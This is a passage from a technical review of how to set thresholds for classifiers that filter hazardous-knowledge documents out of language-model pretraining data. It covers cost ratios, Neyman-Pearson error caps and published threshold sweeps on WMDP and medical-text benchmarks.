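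Chen and colleagues don't publish that proportion or say whether the scores are calibrated or what scale they are on. If the scores were percentile ranks, a threshold of 0.939 would just mean removing the top 6.1% of documents. Without this information, nobody outside the team can convert the threshold into a cost ratio. Chen and colleagues didn't need a cost ratio, because comparing trained models works with any score that ranks documents usefully.

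### When the cost of an error isn't fixed

The cost formula counts every miss equally, but the harm from each miss may depend on how many came before it. If a few documents are enough to teach the model a hazardous technique, further documents on the same technique do little extra damage. If the model needs many examples before it can use the technique at all, the first few misses may do almost nothing and later ones much more.

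The solution is to use marginal costs. Let M be the damage from one more miss at the current threshold, and R the damage from one more over-removal. Lowering the threshold slightly is worthwhile when the documents it would newly remove have a probability of being harmful of at least

R / (R + M)

This looks like the earlier formula, but M and R can change with the threshold. So the developer looks for a threshold that satisfies the formula using the marginal costs at that threshold.

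*Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) derives a similar condition for measures of classifier performance that aren't weighted sums of the errors. The choice of measure affects the best threshold only through the ratio of the measure's rates of change, which corresponds to the ratio of M to R in a filter. *Online Classification with Complex Metrics* (2016) shows that for a broad class of such measures, the best rule is still a single threshold on the probability. A developer whose costs saturate or build up can therefore often still use a single threshold, but needs to choose it differently.

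Suppose that filtering the invented corpus of 1,000 documents at a threshold of 0.2 leaves no misses and causes 100 over-removals. Suppose also that each over-removal costs 1 unit and that the 12 misses at 0.8 cost 100 units in total. A developer who assumes that every miss costs the same will estimate 100 / 12, or about 8.3 units, per miss. But the first 4 misses might account for 80 of the 100 units if the effect saturates, or for only 5 if it builds up.

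| Threshold | Misses | Over-removals | Total cost, fixed cost per miss | Total cost, saturating | Total cost, building up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 | 12 | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 60 | 93 | 140 | 65 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The fixed-cost calculation picks a threshold of 0.5, which is the best choice if damage builds up and the worst if it saturates. Moving from 0.8 to 0.5 removes six harmless documents for every extra harmful one it catches, so it is worthwhile only if each of those misses would do more than 6 units of damage. The fixed cost of 8.3 units is above 6, as is the 11.9 units per miss when damage builds up, but when damage saturates, each of those misses does only 2.5 units. Average and marginal costs lead to different thresholds when they fall on opposite sides of the number of harmless documents removed per harmful one caught.

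Marginal costs can also mislead a developer who tests only small changes to the threshold. In the saturating case, lowering it from 0.8 to 0.5 raises the total cost, so the developer might not try anything lower. But lowering it to 0.2 would reduce the total cost from 112 to 100. When a few documents are enough to do most of the damage, a filter may need to either catch nearly all the harmful documents or let the less obvious ones through.

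Over-removals seem more likely to build up, because a stricter filter eventually removes text that nothing else in the corpus can replace. R would then rise as the threshold falls, which would give the developer a reason to stop lowering it before the filter removes the whole subject.

Both marginal costs may also depend on model size. Rathi and Radford found that document filtering had a larger effect in bigger models. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the compute.

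### The exchange rate between harm and capability

The formulas require both costs in the same unit, but experiments measure them in different ones. Misses might show up as extra points on a test of hazardous knowledge, and over-removals as lost points on a test of general knowledge. To compare them, the developer needs an exchange rate, which is how many points of capability are worth giving up to avoid one point of harmful behavior.

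Suppose 1,000 more misses raise the hazardous score by 0.2 points, and 1,000 more over-removals lower the general score by 0.01. If a point on each score matters equally, a miss is 20 times as bad as an over-removal and the threshold is about 0.048. If a hazardous point matters ten times as much, the threshold falls to about 0.005. Two developers who agree on the measurements but weigh the scores differently could therefore set thresholds almost ten times apart.

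O'Brien and colleagues say that the best of their filtering setups depends on how practitioners balance the two goals. Of the four combinations of filters they compared, two each did worse than another combination on both the hazardous average and the general average. The remaining two both used the term list alone in pretraining, but one then used the two-stage filter during annealing. The hazardous tests were two versions of the WMDP biology questions: the multiple-choice subset without easily guessed answers, and a cloze test, which measures the probability the model assigns to each answer without listing the options in the prompt.

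| Filter during annealing | Hazardous, multiple choice | Hazardous, cloze | Hazardous average | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term list alone | 35.37% | 24.44% | 29.90% | 55.53% |
| Two-stage filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 30.38% | 57.88% |

Compared with the two-stage filter, using the term list alone lowers average hazardous knowledge by 0.48 points and average general performance by 2.35. It is the better choice only for someone willing to give up about five general points to avoid one hazardous point. On the cloze test alone, the required rate is about one general point per hazardous point. On the multiple-choice test alone, the term list is worse at any exchange rate, because the two-stage filter has the better score on both measures. These differences come from single training runs and may partly be noise, but they show that an exchange rate between two tests means little unless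 the tests are specified.

More training runs could make these numbers more precise, but they couldn't determine the exchange rate. That depends partly on facts the runs don't measure, such as how much a higher score on a test of hazardous knowledge raises the chance that someone misuses the model successfully. It also depends on a value judgment about how much risk to accept in return for a model that is more useful to students, doctors and researchers.

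Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020) write in *Imbalanced classification* that putting numbers on the costs of errors is sometimes "difficult or immoral". They mention a workaround that bases the cost ratio on how common each class is. If 1% of documents are harmful, this workaround sets the cost of a miss at 99 times the cost of an over-removal, which gives a threshold of 0.01. The filter then removes every document that is at least as likely to be harmful as an average document in the corpus. This avoids the value judgment, but the cost ratio doesn't reflect how much damage either error does.

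A developer can also cap the rate of one error and minimize the other, without assigning a cost to either. But *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (Tian and Feng, 2021) shows that, under certain conditions, solving a problem with such a cap is equivalent to solving one with a particular set of costs. A developer who chooses a cap may therefore be setting the relative cost of the two errors without knowing what it is.

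## Capping one error rate with Neyman-Pearson classification

Neyman-Pearson classification caps the rate of the more serious error at a chosen level, alpha, and minimizes the other error rate subject to that cap. In a filter for weapons knowledge, the more serious error is usually a miss, so the developer might cap misses at 5% of harmful documents and then try to remove as few harmless ones as possible. Clinicians have used this approach for decades. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, notes that some harms of a wrong diagnosis, such as anxiety and pain, are hard to express as costs, so clinicians fix a test's accuracy for one group of patients and maximize it for the other.

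### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

The method is named after the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result in hypothesis testing. Suppose a developer knew how many times more common each kind of document is among harmful text than among harmless text. The developer could then rank documents by this ratio and remove everything above a cutoff, set as high as the cap on misses allows. By the lemma, no other rule that meets the cap removes fewer harmless documents.

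*A Plug-in Approach to Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Tong, 2013) explains that a cutoff on this ratio is equivalent to a cutoff on the probability that a document is harmful. The ideal ranking is therefore the same as under the cost formula, and only the cutoff differs. In Feng and colleagues' comparison, a developer who wants the fewest total errors removes documents with a probability above 1/2, and one who knows the costs uses the cutoff from the cost formula. A developer who caps one error rate has to estimate the cutoff from labeled examples, because it depends on how harmful documents' scores are distributed.

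No real scorer ranks documents perfectly. The algorithm below finds a good threshold for whatever scorer the developer has, but a different scorer might remove fewer harmless documents under the same cap.

### Setting the threshold from held-out documents

Tong, Feng and Li (2016) give a general algorithm in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. With harmful documents as the protected class, it has three steps:

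1. Set aside n harmful documents that played no part in training the scorer.
2. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest score, so that the filter misses the k − 1 documents below it.

The remaining question is how large k can be. Consider the score that exactly a share alpha of all harmful documents fall below. The true miss rate exceeds alpha if the threshold is higher than this score, and that happens when fewer than k of the held-out documents fall below it. Each held-out document has a probability alpha of doing so, which means that the number that do follows a binomial distribution:

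P(true miss rate > alpha) = P(Binomial(n, alpha) ≤ k − 1)

The developer chooses delta, the highest acceptable probability of failure, and then takes the largest k whose failure probability is at or below delta. A larger k raises the threshold, which reduces over-removals.

The strictest choice is k = 1, where the filter removes every held-out harmful document. Even then, the true miss rate exceeds alpha with probability (1 − alpha)ⁿ. For alpha = 5%, that probability is 5.1% with 58 harmful documents and 4.8% with 59, so 59 is the minimum when delta is also 5%. For alpha = 1% and the same delta, the minimum is 299. In general, a 95% guarantee requires at least about 3/alpha harmful documents.

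With 1,000 documents and alpha = delta = 5%, k is 39, because the probability of failure is 4.3% at k = 39 and 6.0% at k = 40. The filter may therefore miss 38 of the 1,000 held-out documents, or 3.8%, although the cap is 5%. The table shows the same calculation for other sample sizes, with delta still at 5%.

| Cap (alpha) | Held-out harmful documents | k | Share of the sample missed | Average true miss rate |
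|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1 | 0% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 92 | 1 | 0% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 93 | 2 | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 39 | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 10,000 | 464 | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 299 | 1 | 0% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 5 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 84 | 0.8% | 0.8% |

With a small sample, the filter is much stricter than the cap requires, so it removes more harmless documents. Adding a few examples can make the filter even stricter. Going from 59 to 92 examples leaves k at 1 and tends to lower the threshold, because the lowest of 92 scores is usually below the lowest of 59. With 93 examples, k can rise to 2.

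Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) found the same pattern in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*. They used this kind of bound to decide when reviewers searching a large collection, such as the files in a lawsuit, have found 80% of the relevant documents. For one topic, the worst-case review cost was 14 times as high when the sample contained 14 relevant documents, the minimum for their target, as when it contained 30.

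The algorithm uses only the order of the harmful documents' scores, so it doesn't need calibrated scores or an estimate of how common harmful documents are in the corpus. A team could apply it to a scorer like the one Chen and colleagues used, whose threshold of 0.939 has no clear meaning as a probability. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) applies the method to text classification and proves that the ideal rule under a cap stays the same when the proportions of the two classes change. Its settings were loose, with a 20% cap and an allowed 30% chance of exceeding it.

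No published pretraining filter appears to use Neyman-Pearson classification. None of the five projects that disclosed how they chose a threshold used it, and a brief search of preprints found no examples. Developers may still use it without disclosing it.

### Why the sample miss rate shouldn't equal the cap

A developer who wants to cap the miss rate at 5% might choose the threshold at which the filter misses 50 of 1,000 held-out harmful documents. The true miss rate would then have about a 54% chance of exceeding 5%. The sample's miss rate is about as likely to be below the true rate as above it, so setting it equal to the cap leaves no margin for sampling error.

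Tong and colleagues showed this by simulating 1,000 datasets of 1,000 points each. When they set the threshold so that the sample error rate was at most 5%, only about half of the classifiers had a true error rate below 5%. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the error over five parts of the data, did no better.

Tuning error costs until the error rate in a sample meets the limit has the same weakness. Li, Tong and Li (2020) tested this approach in *Bridging Cost-sensitive and Neyman-Pearson Paradigms for Asymmetric Binary Classification*, using four types of classifier on three simulated data distributions. They raised the cost of the serious error until its rate in held-out data was at most 10%. The true rate stayed at or below 10% in every run for three of the twelve combinations of classifier and distribution, but it exceeded 10% in 82.5% of runs for the worst combination.

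Huang distinguishes meeting a target on average from meeting it with high probability. With 1,000 documents, setting k at 50 gives an average true miss rate just under 5%, but the rate still exceeds 5% in about 48% of samples. Meeting the target on average may be enough for someone who sets thresholds hundreds of times, but a developer about to train one expensive model has more use for meeting it with high probability.

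The developer also can't set the threshold with the documents that trained the scorer, because a scorer tends to give those documents higher scores than new harmful documents, which would push the threshold too high. *Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem this creates when examples are scarce. A team that has 50 examples of the protected class and accepts a 10% chance of exceeding a 5% cap must reserve 45 of them to set the threshold, which leaves five for training. The paper's method uses every example for both purposes, but it assumes that the features of each class follow a bell-shaped distribution, which is hard to justify for web text.

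Trying several scorers on the same held-out documents also weakens the guarantee. If the developer keeps the scorer that removes the fewest harmless documents, they may be picking one whose threshold is too high by chance.

### What breaks the guarantee in a web corpus

The binomial calculation assumes that the held-out documents are independent random draws from the harmful documents in the corpus. Existing labeled sets, such as the scientific papers and rewritten papers that O'Brien and colleagues used to calculate recall, are far from meeting that assumption.

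Suppose a developer sets the threshold using papers alone, and the filter misses 4% of harmful papers. If a third of the harmful documents in the corpus are forum posts and the filter misses 40% of those, the overall miss rate is 16%. Collecting more papers would make the developer more confident about the miss rate on papers but wouldn't reveal the higher rate on forum posts. Rewriting papers to enlarge the sample doesn't help much either. Ten versions of one paper are likely to get similar scores, so a thousand documents made from a hundred papers carry less information than the formula assumes.

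A guarantee of this kind can fail on unfamiliar data. In *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers*, Simić (2020) set error limits for a neural network that judges whether a set of numbers comes from a normal distribution. The limits held in most of his tests but not for larger samples from one group of distributions, which differed from those the network had trained on.

Audits that label only flagged documents cause a more predictable failure. In the invented corpus of 1,000 documents, a filter at 0.8 misses 12 of the 40 harmful ones. If the team draws its held-out examples from the flagged documents, every example scores at least 0.8, so the algorithm will choose a threshold of at least 0.8. The true miss rate is then at least 30%, however many examples the team labels. Minder and colleagues audited only documents above their cut, so their audit couldn't have supplied the examples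 for this algorithm.

A random sample of the whole corpus avoids the problem, but it requires many labels when harmful documents are rare. If one document in 1,000 is harmful, a team has to label about 59,000 random documents to find 59 harmful ones, and about a million to find 1,000. *DEMUN* (2026), for example, describes a search for sheet music in scanned library books. Its first filter flagged about 100,000 of 4 million pages, and about 1,500 of the flagged pages contained music. Checking the flagged pages was enough to estimate the false alarms, but counting the misses exactly would have required labeling all 4 million.

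Common audit sample sizes are much too small for this purpose. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that random samples of 385 or even 2,400 documents give only a coarse estimate of recall. If 1% of documents are harmful, a sample of 2,400 contains about 24 harmful ones, less than half the minimum needed for a 5% cap.

Labeling errors can make the filter either too strict or too lax. Harmless documents mislabeled as harmful usually get low scores, so they end up near the bottom of the sorted list, where the algorithm picks its threshold. If 50 of 1,000 held-out documents are actually harmless and score below all the others, the threshold, which is the 39th-lowest score, belongs to one of them. The filter would then miss almost no harmful documents but might remove a lot of harmless text. With only 59 held-out documents, a single mislabeled one can have the same effect.

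Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021) studied this case in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*. In one of their simulated examples, 15% of the items labeled as the protected class actually belong to the other class. With plenty of data, a 5% cap on the serious error then produces a true rate of about 0.6%, while the other error rises from about 36% to 70%. They developed a correction that recovers some of this loss, but it keeps the guarantee only if the user supplies a deliberately low estimate of how noisy the labels are. An estimate that is right on average will sometimes be too high, and the corrected threshold then allows too many serious errors.

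Their model treats labeling mistakes as random. It is more dangerous for a filter if the labeler overlooks the same disguised or informal documents as the scorer. Those documents never enter the held-out harmful set, so its lowest scores are missing and the threshold comes out too high. This could easily happen when a language model labels both the scorer's training data and the held-out documents.

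### A cap on the share of misses doesn't limit their number

A 5% cap limits the share of harmful documents that the filter misses, so the number it misses depends on how many there are. If 0.1% of the 410 million documents in O'Brien and colleagues' main pretraining set were harmful, a filter that exactly met the cap would leave 20,500 harmful documents in the set. If 1% were harmful, the same filter would leave 205,000.

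To allow no more than 100 misses out of 410,000 harmful documents, the developer needs a cap of about 0.024%. The minimum sample is then about 12,300 harmful documents, and the filter has to catch all of them. In *Extreme Binary Classification*, Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026) propose a method for caps that are too small for the available sample. They assume that the most extreme scores follow a standard statistical pattern and extrapolate beyond the lowest score in the sample. They call their analysis an optimistic scenario because some common distributions approach that pattern slowly. A harm filter would also have to extrapolate to unusual documents, which may not resemble its known examples.

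A filter can also meet the cap while missing the longest harmful documents, or the few that teach the model the most.

### Capping over-removal instead

A developer can also use the same algorithm to cap the share of harmless documents the filter removes, while missing as little harmful text as possible. The developer scores held-out harmless documents, sorts them from highest to lowest and sets the threshold just above the k-th highest score. With 1,000 documents and a 5% cap, k is again 39, so the filter removes 38 of them.

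This version is much easier to carry out because almost all randomly sampled documents are harmless. Labeling about 3,000 documents is enough to find the 2,995 harmless ones needed for a cap of 0.1%. A few harmful documents mislabeled as harmless would tend to raise the threshold, which keeps over-removal within the cap but lets more harmful text through.

Developers of detectors for machine-written text already work this way. *RAID* (2024), a benchmark for these detectors, adjusts each detector's threshold until the share of human-written text it flags is within 0.05 percentage points of a fixed target. At commonly used thresholds, neural detectors often flagged more than 10% of human text and never less than 1%. *RAID* concludes that users must calibrate a detector on human writing from the domain where they will use it.

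A cap on over-removal resembles a removal budget, but harmful documents also count toward the budget. In the invented corpus, filtering at 0.5 removes 60 of the 960 harmless documents, or 6.25%, and 96 documents in total, or 9.6%. Suppose a second corpus of the same size has 200 harmful documents instead of 40, with the same spread of scores within each class. A 6.25% cap on over-removal leaves the threshold at 0.5, and the filter removes 180 harmful documents and 50 harmless ones. A 9.6% budget allows only 96 removals, so at least 104 harmful documents stay in the training data. In a corpus of this size with one harmful document, using the full budget would remove at least 95 harmless ones.

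A budget needs no labels beyond those used to train the scorer, and it fixes how much replacement data the developer needs. But a developer can't tell the error rates from the budget alone. At a precision of 0.45, Glarou and Jaggi's 20% budget removes about 12% of non-medical text, if medical documents are of average length.

*Theory of Optimal Bayesian Feature Filtering* (2019), which is about choosing variables for statistical models, makes a similar comparison between a fixed cutoff, a fixed number of items and a cap on errors. All three use the same ranking but stop at different points. The cap limits the expected number of errors, not the error rate. A filter with calibrated scores could apply the same kind of cap by removing documents from the highest score down and adding up their probabilities of being harmless until the total reached the limit.

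### The cost ratio behind a cap

When the true error rates are known, each cap corresponds to a pair of costs that gives the same ideal rule, as Li and colleagues explain. Tian and Feng show where the costs come from. They turn the cap into a penalty, so that the developer minimizes

over-removal rate + λ × (miss rate − alpha)

Here λ (lambda) is the increase in the over-removal rate that the developer accepts for each unit of reduction in the miss rate. Dividing each error's weight by the share of documents in its class converts the rates into costs per document. If π is the share of documents that are harmful, a miss costs λ/π and an over-removal costs 1/(1 − π), so

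C_FN / C_FP = λ × (1 − π) / π

This ratio is the number of extra harmless documents that the filter removes to catch one more harmful document at the cap. In the invented corpus, it is 6 when the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 removes 40 more harmless documents and catches 4 more harmful ones, or 10 for each. If these are the only thresholds available, each cap makes sense for a certain range of cost ratios:

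| Cap on the miss rate | Threshold | Cost of a miss, in over-removals |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.8 | Less than 6 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 6 to 10 |
| 0% | 0.2 | More than 10 |

A developer who chooses a 10% cap is therefore acting as if a miss were 6 to 10 times as bad as an over-removal. If the corpus had 9,600 harmless documents instead of 960, with the same spread of scores, catching each extra harmful document would mean removing ten times as many harmless ones, and the same cap would imply that a miss is 60 to 100 times as bad. Copying a cap from one corpus to another can change the value judgment it implies without anyone deciding to change it.

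Tong and colleagues offer a plot to help users choose alpha. For each possible cap, it shows a range that probably contains the other error rate. They tested the plot on 6,365 records used to forecast state-led mass killings, only 60 of which were followed by a killing. If political scientists wanted a false-alarm rate of at most 40%, the plot suggested a cap of about 20% on missed killings. A filter developer could use the same plot to estimate how much harmless text the filter would remove at each cap. The plot wouldn't show how either error affects the trained model.

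Whether a cap is worth having could depend on that effect. In the invented corpus, tightening the cap from 30% to 10% removes 48 more harmless documents. That is a good trade if the damage grows steadily with the number of misses, but a poor one if the 4 remaining misses are enough to cause most of the damage. To find out which is closer to the truth, the developer has to train models on data with different numbers of misses and test them.

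## Comparing models trained at different thresholds

In a threshold sweep, a developer filters one corpus with one scorer at several thresholds, trains an otherwise identical model on each version, and gives all the models the same tests. Chen and colleagues, O'Brien and colleagues, and Rathi and Radford have each published such a comparison, and all three found that filtering reduced the unwanted knowledge with little loss in most other abilities. A developer can't tell from their results how much of any change came from misses and how much from over-removals.

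### One move, two errors

Every step in a sweep changes both errors. In the invented corpus of 1,000 documents, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 removes 8 more harmful documents and 48 more harmless ones, and the trained models differ because of all 56. Suppose removing one harmful document lowers the score on a test of hazardous knowledge by x points, and removing one harmless document lowers it by y. The sweep measures only the sum:

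8x + 48y

We can't assume y is zero, because harmless biology text can teach background that helps a model answer hazardous questions. The same problem affects tests of general ability, because a harmful document may also teach ordinary science.

Another step in the sweep gives another equation. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 removes 4 more harmful documents and 40 more harmless ones. If the hazardous score falls by 0.88 points in the first step and 0.48 in the next, then x is 0.095 and y is 0.0025. If the second drop were 0.53 points instead, y would more than double to 0.0056, and if it were 0.43, y would be negative. The noise in real tests is much larger than these 0.05-point differences. The estimates are this sensitive because the two steps remove similar mixtures, with 6 and 10 harmless documents for each harmful one. The calculation also assumes that documents scoring 0.7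 influence the model as much as documents scoring 0.3.

A developer who only wants to choose a threshold for one scorer doesn't need to separate x from y. The sweep measures the net effect of each change in threshold, which is enough to pick the best threshold tried if the developer has an exchange rate between the tests. But the result applies only to that scorer, corpus, replacement data and model size. If the developer later gets a better scorer, or a corpus with more harmful text, the old sweep won't show where to set the new threshold. Separate estimates of x and y would help, but they require experiments that change one type of error while holding the other fixed.

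### Anthropic's trade-off curves

Chen and colleagues trained models in pairs, one on filtered data and one on the same number of unfiltered examples. For multiple-choice tests, they calculated how much of the unfiltered model's margin above chance the filtered model kept:

(accuracy with filtering − 25%) / (accuracy without filtering − 25%)

A result of 1 means filtering changed nothing. At the threshold they chose, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which gives 5.8 / 8.7, or 0.67. For prose and code, they compared perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and rescaled it so that 1 again means no change.

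They then plotted the hazardous score against each harmless score, with one point for each threshold. Researchers can use plots like these to compare scorers even if nobody knows what probabilities the scorers' outputs correspond to. One scorer is better than another if it leaves less hazardous knowledge at the same level of harmless ability. Apart from the noisy mathematics results, filtering didn't seem to lower any of the harmless scores.

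Both WMDP figures have a margin of ±0.4 points. If these are independent standard errors, the drop of 2.9 points is about five times its standard error, so filtering almost certainly had an effect. But the reported 33% reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 44%. Chen and colleagues don't say whether their margins include differences between training runs. If the margins leave those out, the range should be wider. The harmless tests showed no significant drop, but a drop smaller than the noise could have gone undetected.

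The steady natural science score is weak evidence about x and y. If the filter had removed a lot of ordinary chemistry and biology, that score should have fallen, so over-removals probably explain little of the drop on WMDP. However, the natural science questions may not cover the background knowledge that hazardous questions require.

On the same curves, the small fine-tuned scorer did better than the large prompted model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The ranking was the opposite on the synthetic test documents, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 score of 0.96 and the small scorer had 0.94. Chen and colleagues made the harmful test documents by asking a model to answer WMDP questions, and the harmless ones by asking it to answer chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. A scorer could do well on this test without being good at judging web pages.

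Claude was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues used it only as a second step, and the combined filter didn't lower the WMDP score. If Claude reviewed only the documents that the small scorer had flagged, it could only return documents to the training set, and these may have included most of the influential text. Chen and colleagues suggest that a short description can't capture a definition of harm that a model can learn from labeled examples. They also tried flagging documents that mentioned hazardous names from a list, which could only remove more documents. This didn't consistently improve the trade-off, perhaps because the small scorer already caught most of those documents.

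Rathi and Radford found better agreement between classification tests and trained models. They compared classifiers at thresholds that each removed 20% of tokens, and the more accurate classifiers made better filters. Their test set came from the corpus they were filtering, which may be why its ranking of the classifiers matched how well they worked as filters.

### The Deep Ignorance models

O'Brien and colleagues compared two filters in each of two training stages, which gave four combinations. Their paper also lists a model filtered at a ModernBERT threshold of 0.5 but omits its test results, as they note in their online collection of models. The model's scores appear on EleutherAI's web page for the unfiltered model, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*. The last column below averages the general tests except LAMBADA, which asks a model to supply the final word of a passage.

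| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | WMDP multiple choice | WMDP cloze | WMDP average | General average | Without LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 39.66% | 56.05% | 59.04% |
| Two-stage, 0.5 | Two-stage, 0.5 | 38.02% | 29.37% | 33.70% | 55.83% | 58.82% |
| Two-stage, 0.0105 | Two-stage, 0.0105 | 35.25% | 25.74% | 30.50% | 57.37% | 59.22% |
| Two-stage, 0.0105 | Term list alone | 36.75% | 25.19% | 30.97% | 56.22% | 58.68% |
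| Term list alone | Two-stage, 0.0105 | 33.99% | 26.77% | 30.38% | 57.88% | 59.16% |
| Term list alone | Term list alone | 35.37% | 24.44% | 29.90% | 55.53% | 58.28% |

Four of these models used the same setting in both stages, and together they form a threshold sweep. The term list removes every document that the two-stage filter removes at 0.0105, which in turn removes every document it removes at 0.5. The effect of each extra removal shrank quickly:

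| Change in filter | Extra annealing documents removed | Fall in WMDP average | Fall per 1% of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None to 0.5 | 2.02% | 5.96 points | 3.0 points |
| 0.5 to 0.0105 | 2.94% | 3.20 points | 1.1 points |
| 0.0105 to term list alone | 4.40% | 0.60 points | 0.1 points |

The last column is only a rough guide, because the filters also removed pretraining documents, in different proportions. The loosest filter removed less than 1% of the pretraining documents but produced about 60% of the total reduction, as a developer would expect from a scorer that ranks documents reasonably well.

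Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.0105 still seems to have been worthwhile, even though O'Brien and colleagues chose the lower value with little tuning. On these tests, WMDP scores fell in both formats, and the general average without LAMBADA rose slightly. Dropping ModernBERT and removing every document flagged by the term list brought almost no further improvement.

Part of that flattening comes from the cloze test, though. The model filtered at 0.0105 scored 25.74%, and chance is 25%, so a stricter filter could barely lower the score. A developer could mistake the flattening for evidence that the remaining misses are harmless. The multiple-choice scores also stopped falling, but they were still about ten points above chance at both settings. Some of that margin may come from models guessing well from the options.

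### How one test moved the general average

LAMBADA uses passages whose last word people can guess only if they have read the whole passage. The general averages of the six models in the table span 2.35 points with LAMBADA included and 0.94 points without it.

LAMBADA also accounts for most of the surprising improvement over the unfiltered model. The model with the term list in pretraining and the two-stage filter in annealing averaged 1.83 points higher than the unfiltered one across four tests. Its LAMBADA score was 6.97 points higher, which contributes 1.74 of the 1.83 points.

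LAMBADA scores can change a lot for reasons that have little to do with filtering. According to EleutherAI, the unfiltered model's score fell from 63.03% to 47.08% after annealing on higher-quality data, while its MMLU score rose by about two points. A later safety treatment designed to disrupt hazardous knowledge raised its LAMBADA score to 51.85%, though it is hard to see how that treatment could have improved the model's reading. The annealing data contained many question-and-answer examples, so LAMBADA may partly measure how inclined a model is to continue a story in the expected way.

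The filter's replacement data could also have had a real effect on LAMBADA. Both models that used the two-stage filter at 0.0105 during annealing scored above 51%, and both models that used the term list scored below 49%. Such an effect would come from the data mix, so it would be poor evidence that the filter preserved general ability.

The measured trade-off between harm and capability depends on whether the average includes LAMBADA. With all four tests, using the term list throughout instead of the two-stage filter in annealing loses about five general points for each hazardous point it removes. Without LAMBADA, it loses about 1.8. A developer willing to give up three general points for one hazardous point would therefore choose the two-stage filter if the average included LAMBADA and the term list if it didn't.

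### What one training run per setting can support

O'Brien and colleagues trained one model for each combination, so their table doesn't directly show how much scores vary between identical training runs. The two WMDP tests have 868 and 1,076 questions, and that limited number alone gives each model's average a standard error of roughly one point. The four strictest models are only 1.07 points apart, so their order means very little. The gap of 3.20 points between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.0105 is about twice the standard error of a difference. All five filtered models scored 6 to 10 points below the unfiltered one, which is hard to attribute to chance.

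Because the filters are nested, one that removes more documents should leave less hazardous knowledge, so reversals suggest noise. When pretraining used the two-stage filter, switching to the stricter term list for annealing raised the WMDP average from 30.50% to 30.97%. Before annealing, the model pretrained with the two-stage filter had a lower WMDP average than the one pretrained with the term list (29.12% against 29.47%), although the two-stage filter had removed fewer documents. It also scored 2.4 points lower on MMLU. Differences in replacement data could have contributed, but that MMLU gap is larger than any among the four fully trained models with the strictest filters.

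The grid combines each annealing filter with both pretraining filters, so a reader can average over pairs of runs. The two models with the term list in annealing averaged 30.4% on WMDP, the same as the two with the two-stage filter. On MMLU they averaged 43.2%, compared with 44.4% for the two-stage filter, and the term list did worse in both pairs. This suggests that the extra annealing documents the term list removed were mostly over-removals, and that losing them slightly reduced MMLU accuracy.

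In a case like this, a sweep can come close to isolating the damage from over-removal. All the extra documents had ModernBERT scores below 0.0105, so if those scores are roughly right, nearly all of them were harmless. But the two-stage filter also added scientific text as replacement data, so the difference on MMLU includes the benefit of that text.

### Removing between 3% and 50% of tokens

Rathi and Radford ran the widest of the three sweeps. They tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with 521 million parameters, using one classifier that judged whole documents and another that judged individual tokens. Their thresholds removed between 3% and 50% of the training tokens. These small models were too weak for multiple-choice exams, so the researchers measured loss on medical papers and on biology papers, because biology was the closest subject they wanted to preserve.

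Token filtering gave a better trade-off than document filtering, with lower loss on biology text for the same loss on medical text. Medical content is scattered through the corpus, and only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. A document filter therefore removes about as much non-medical text as medical text even when it correctly identifies every document it removes, and changing the threshold can't fix this.

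Rathi and Radford treat equal medical loss as equal recall, and lower biology loss as higher precision. A threshold sweep alone can't justify this, because either error can affect either loss. Removing useful biology text could raise medical loss, and removing medical papers could raise biology loss because they also teach biology. Comparing two filters is still more informative than varying the threshold of one. When two models have the same medical loss but different biology losses, they probably differ mainly in how much harmless text was removed from their training data.

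### Larger models and later filtering

Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, measured each filtered model's loss on medical text, and estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. At the largest size, an unfiltered model would need about 30 times less compute than the model trained with document filtering. It would need more than 7,000 times less than the model trained with the better of two token-filtering methods, which hid medical tokens from the model entirely. Both gaps grew with model size.

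The figure of 7,000 is less certain than the 30. If training data grew in proportion to model size, the largest model used about 900 times as much compute as the smallest. An unfiltered model with 1/7,000 of the largest model's compute would be smaller than any in the series, so the estimate seems to extend the trend beyond the measured range. Multiple-choice tests still support the general finding. The 1.8-billion-parameter filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions but about as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects, except that token filtering slightly lowered biology scores.

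A sweep on small models could therefore underestimate how much a filter will suppress a capability in a large one. Rathi and Radford's results don't show whether the best threshold changes with model size, because they used only the threshold with the best F1 score for their largest models. They also warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. A threshold chosen with small models would then be too loose.

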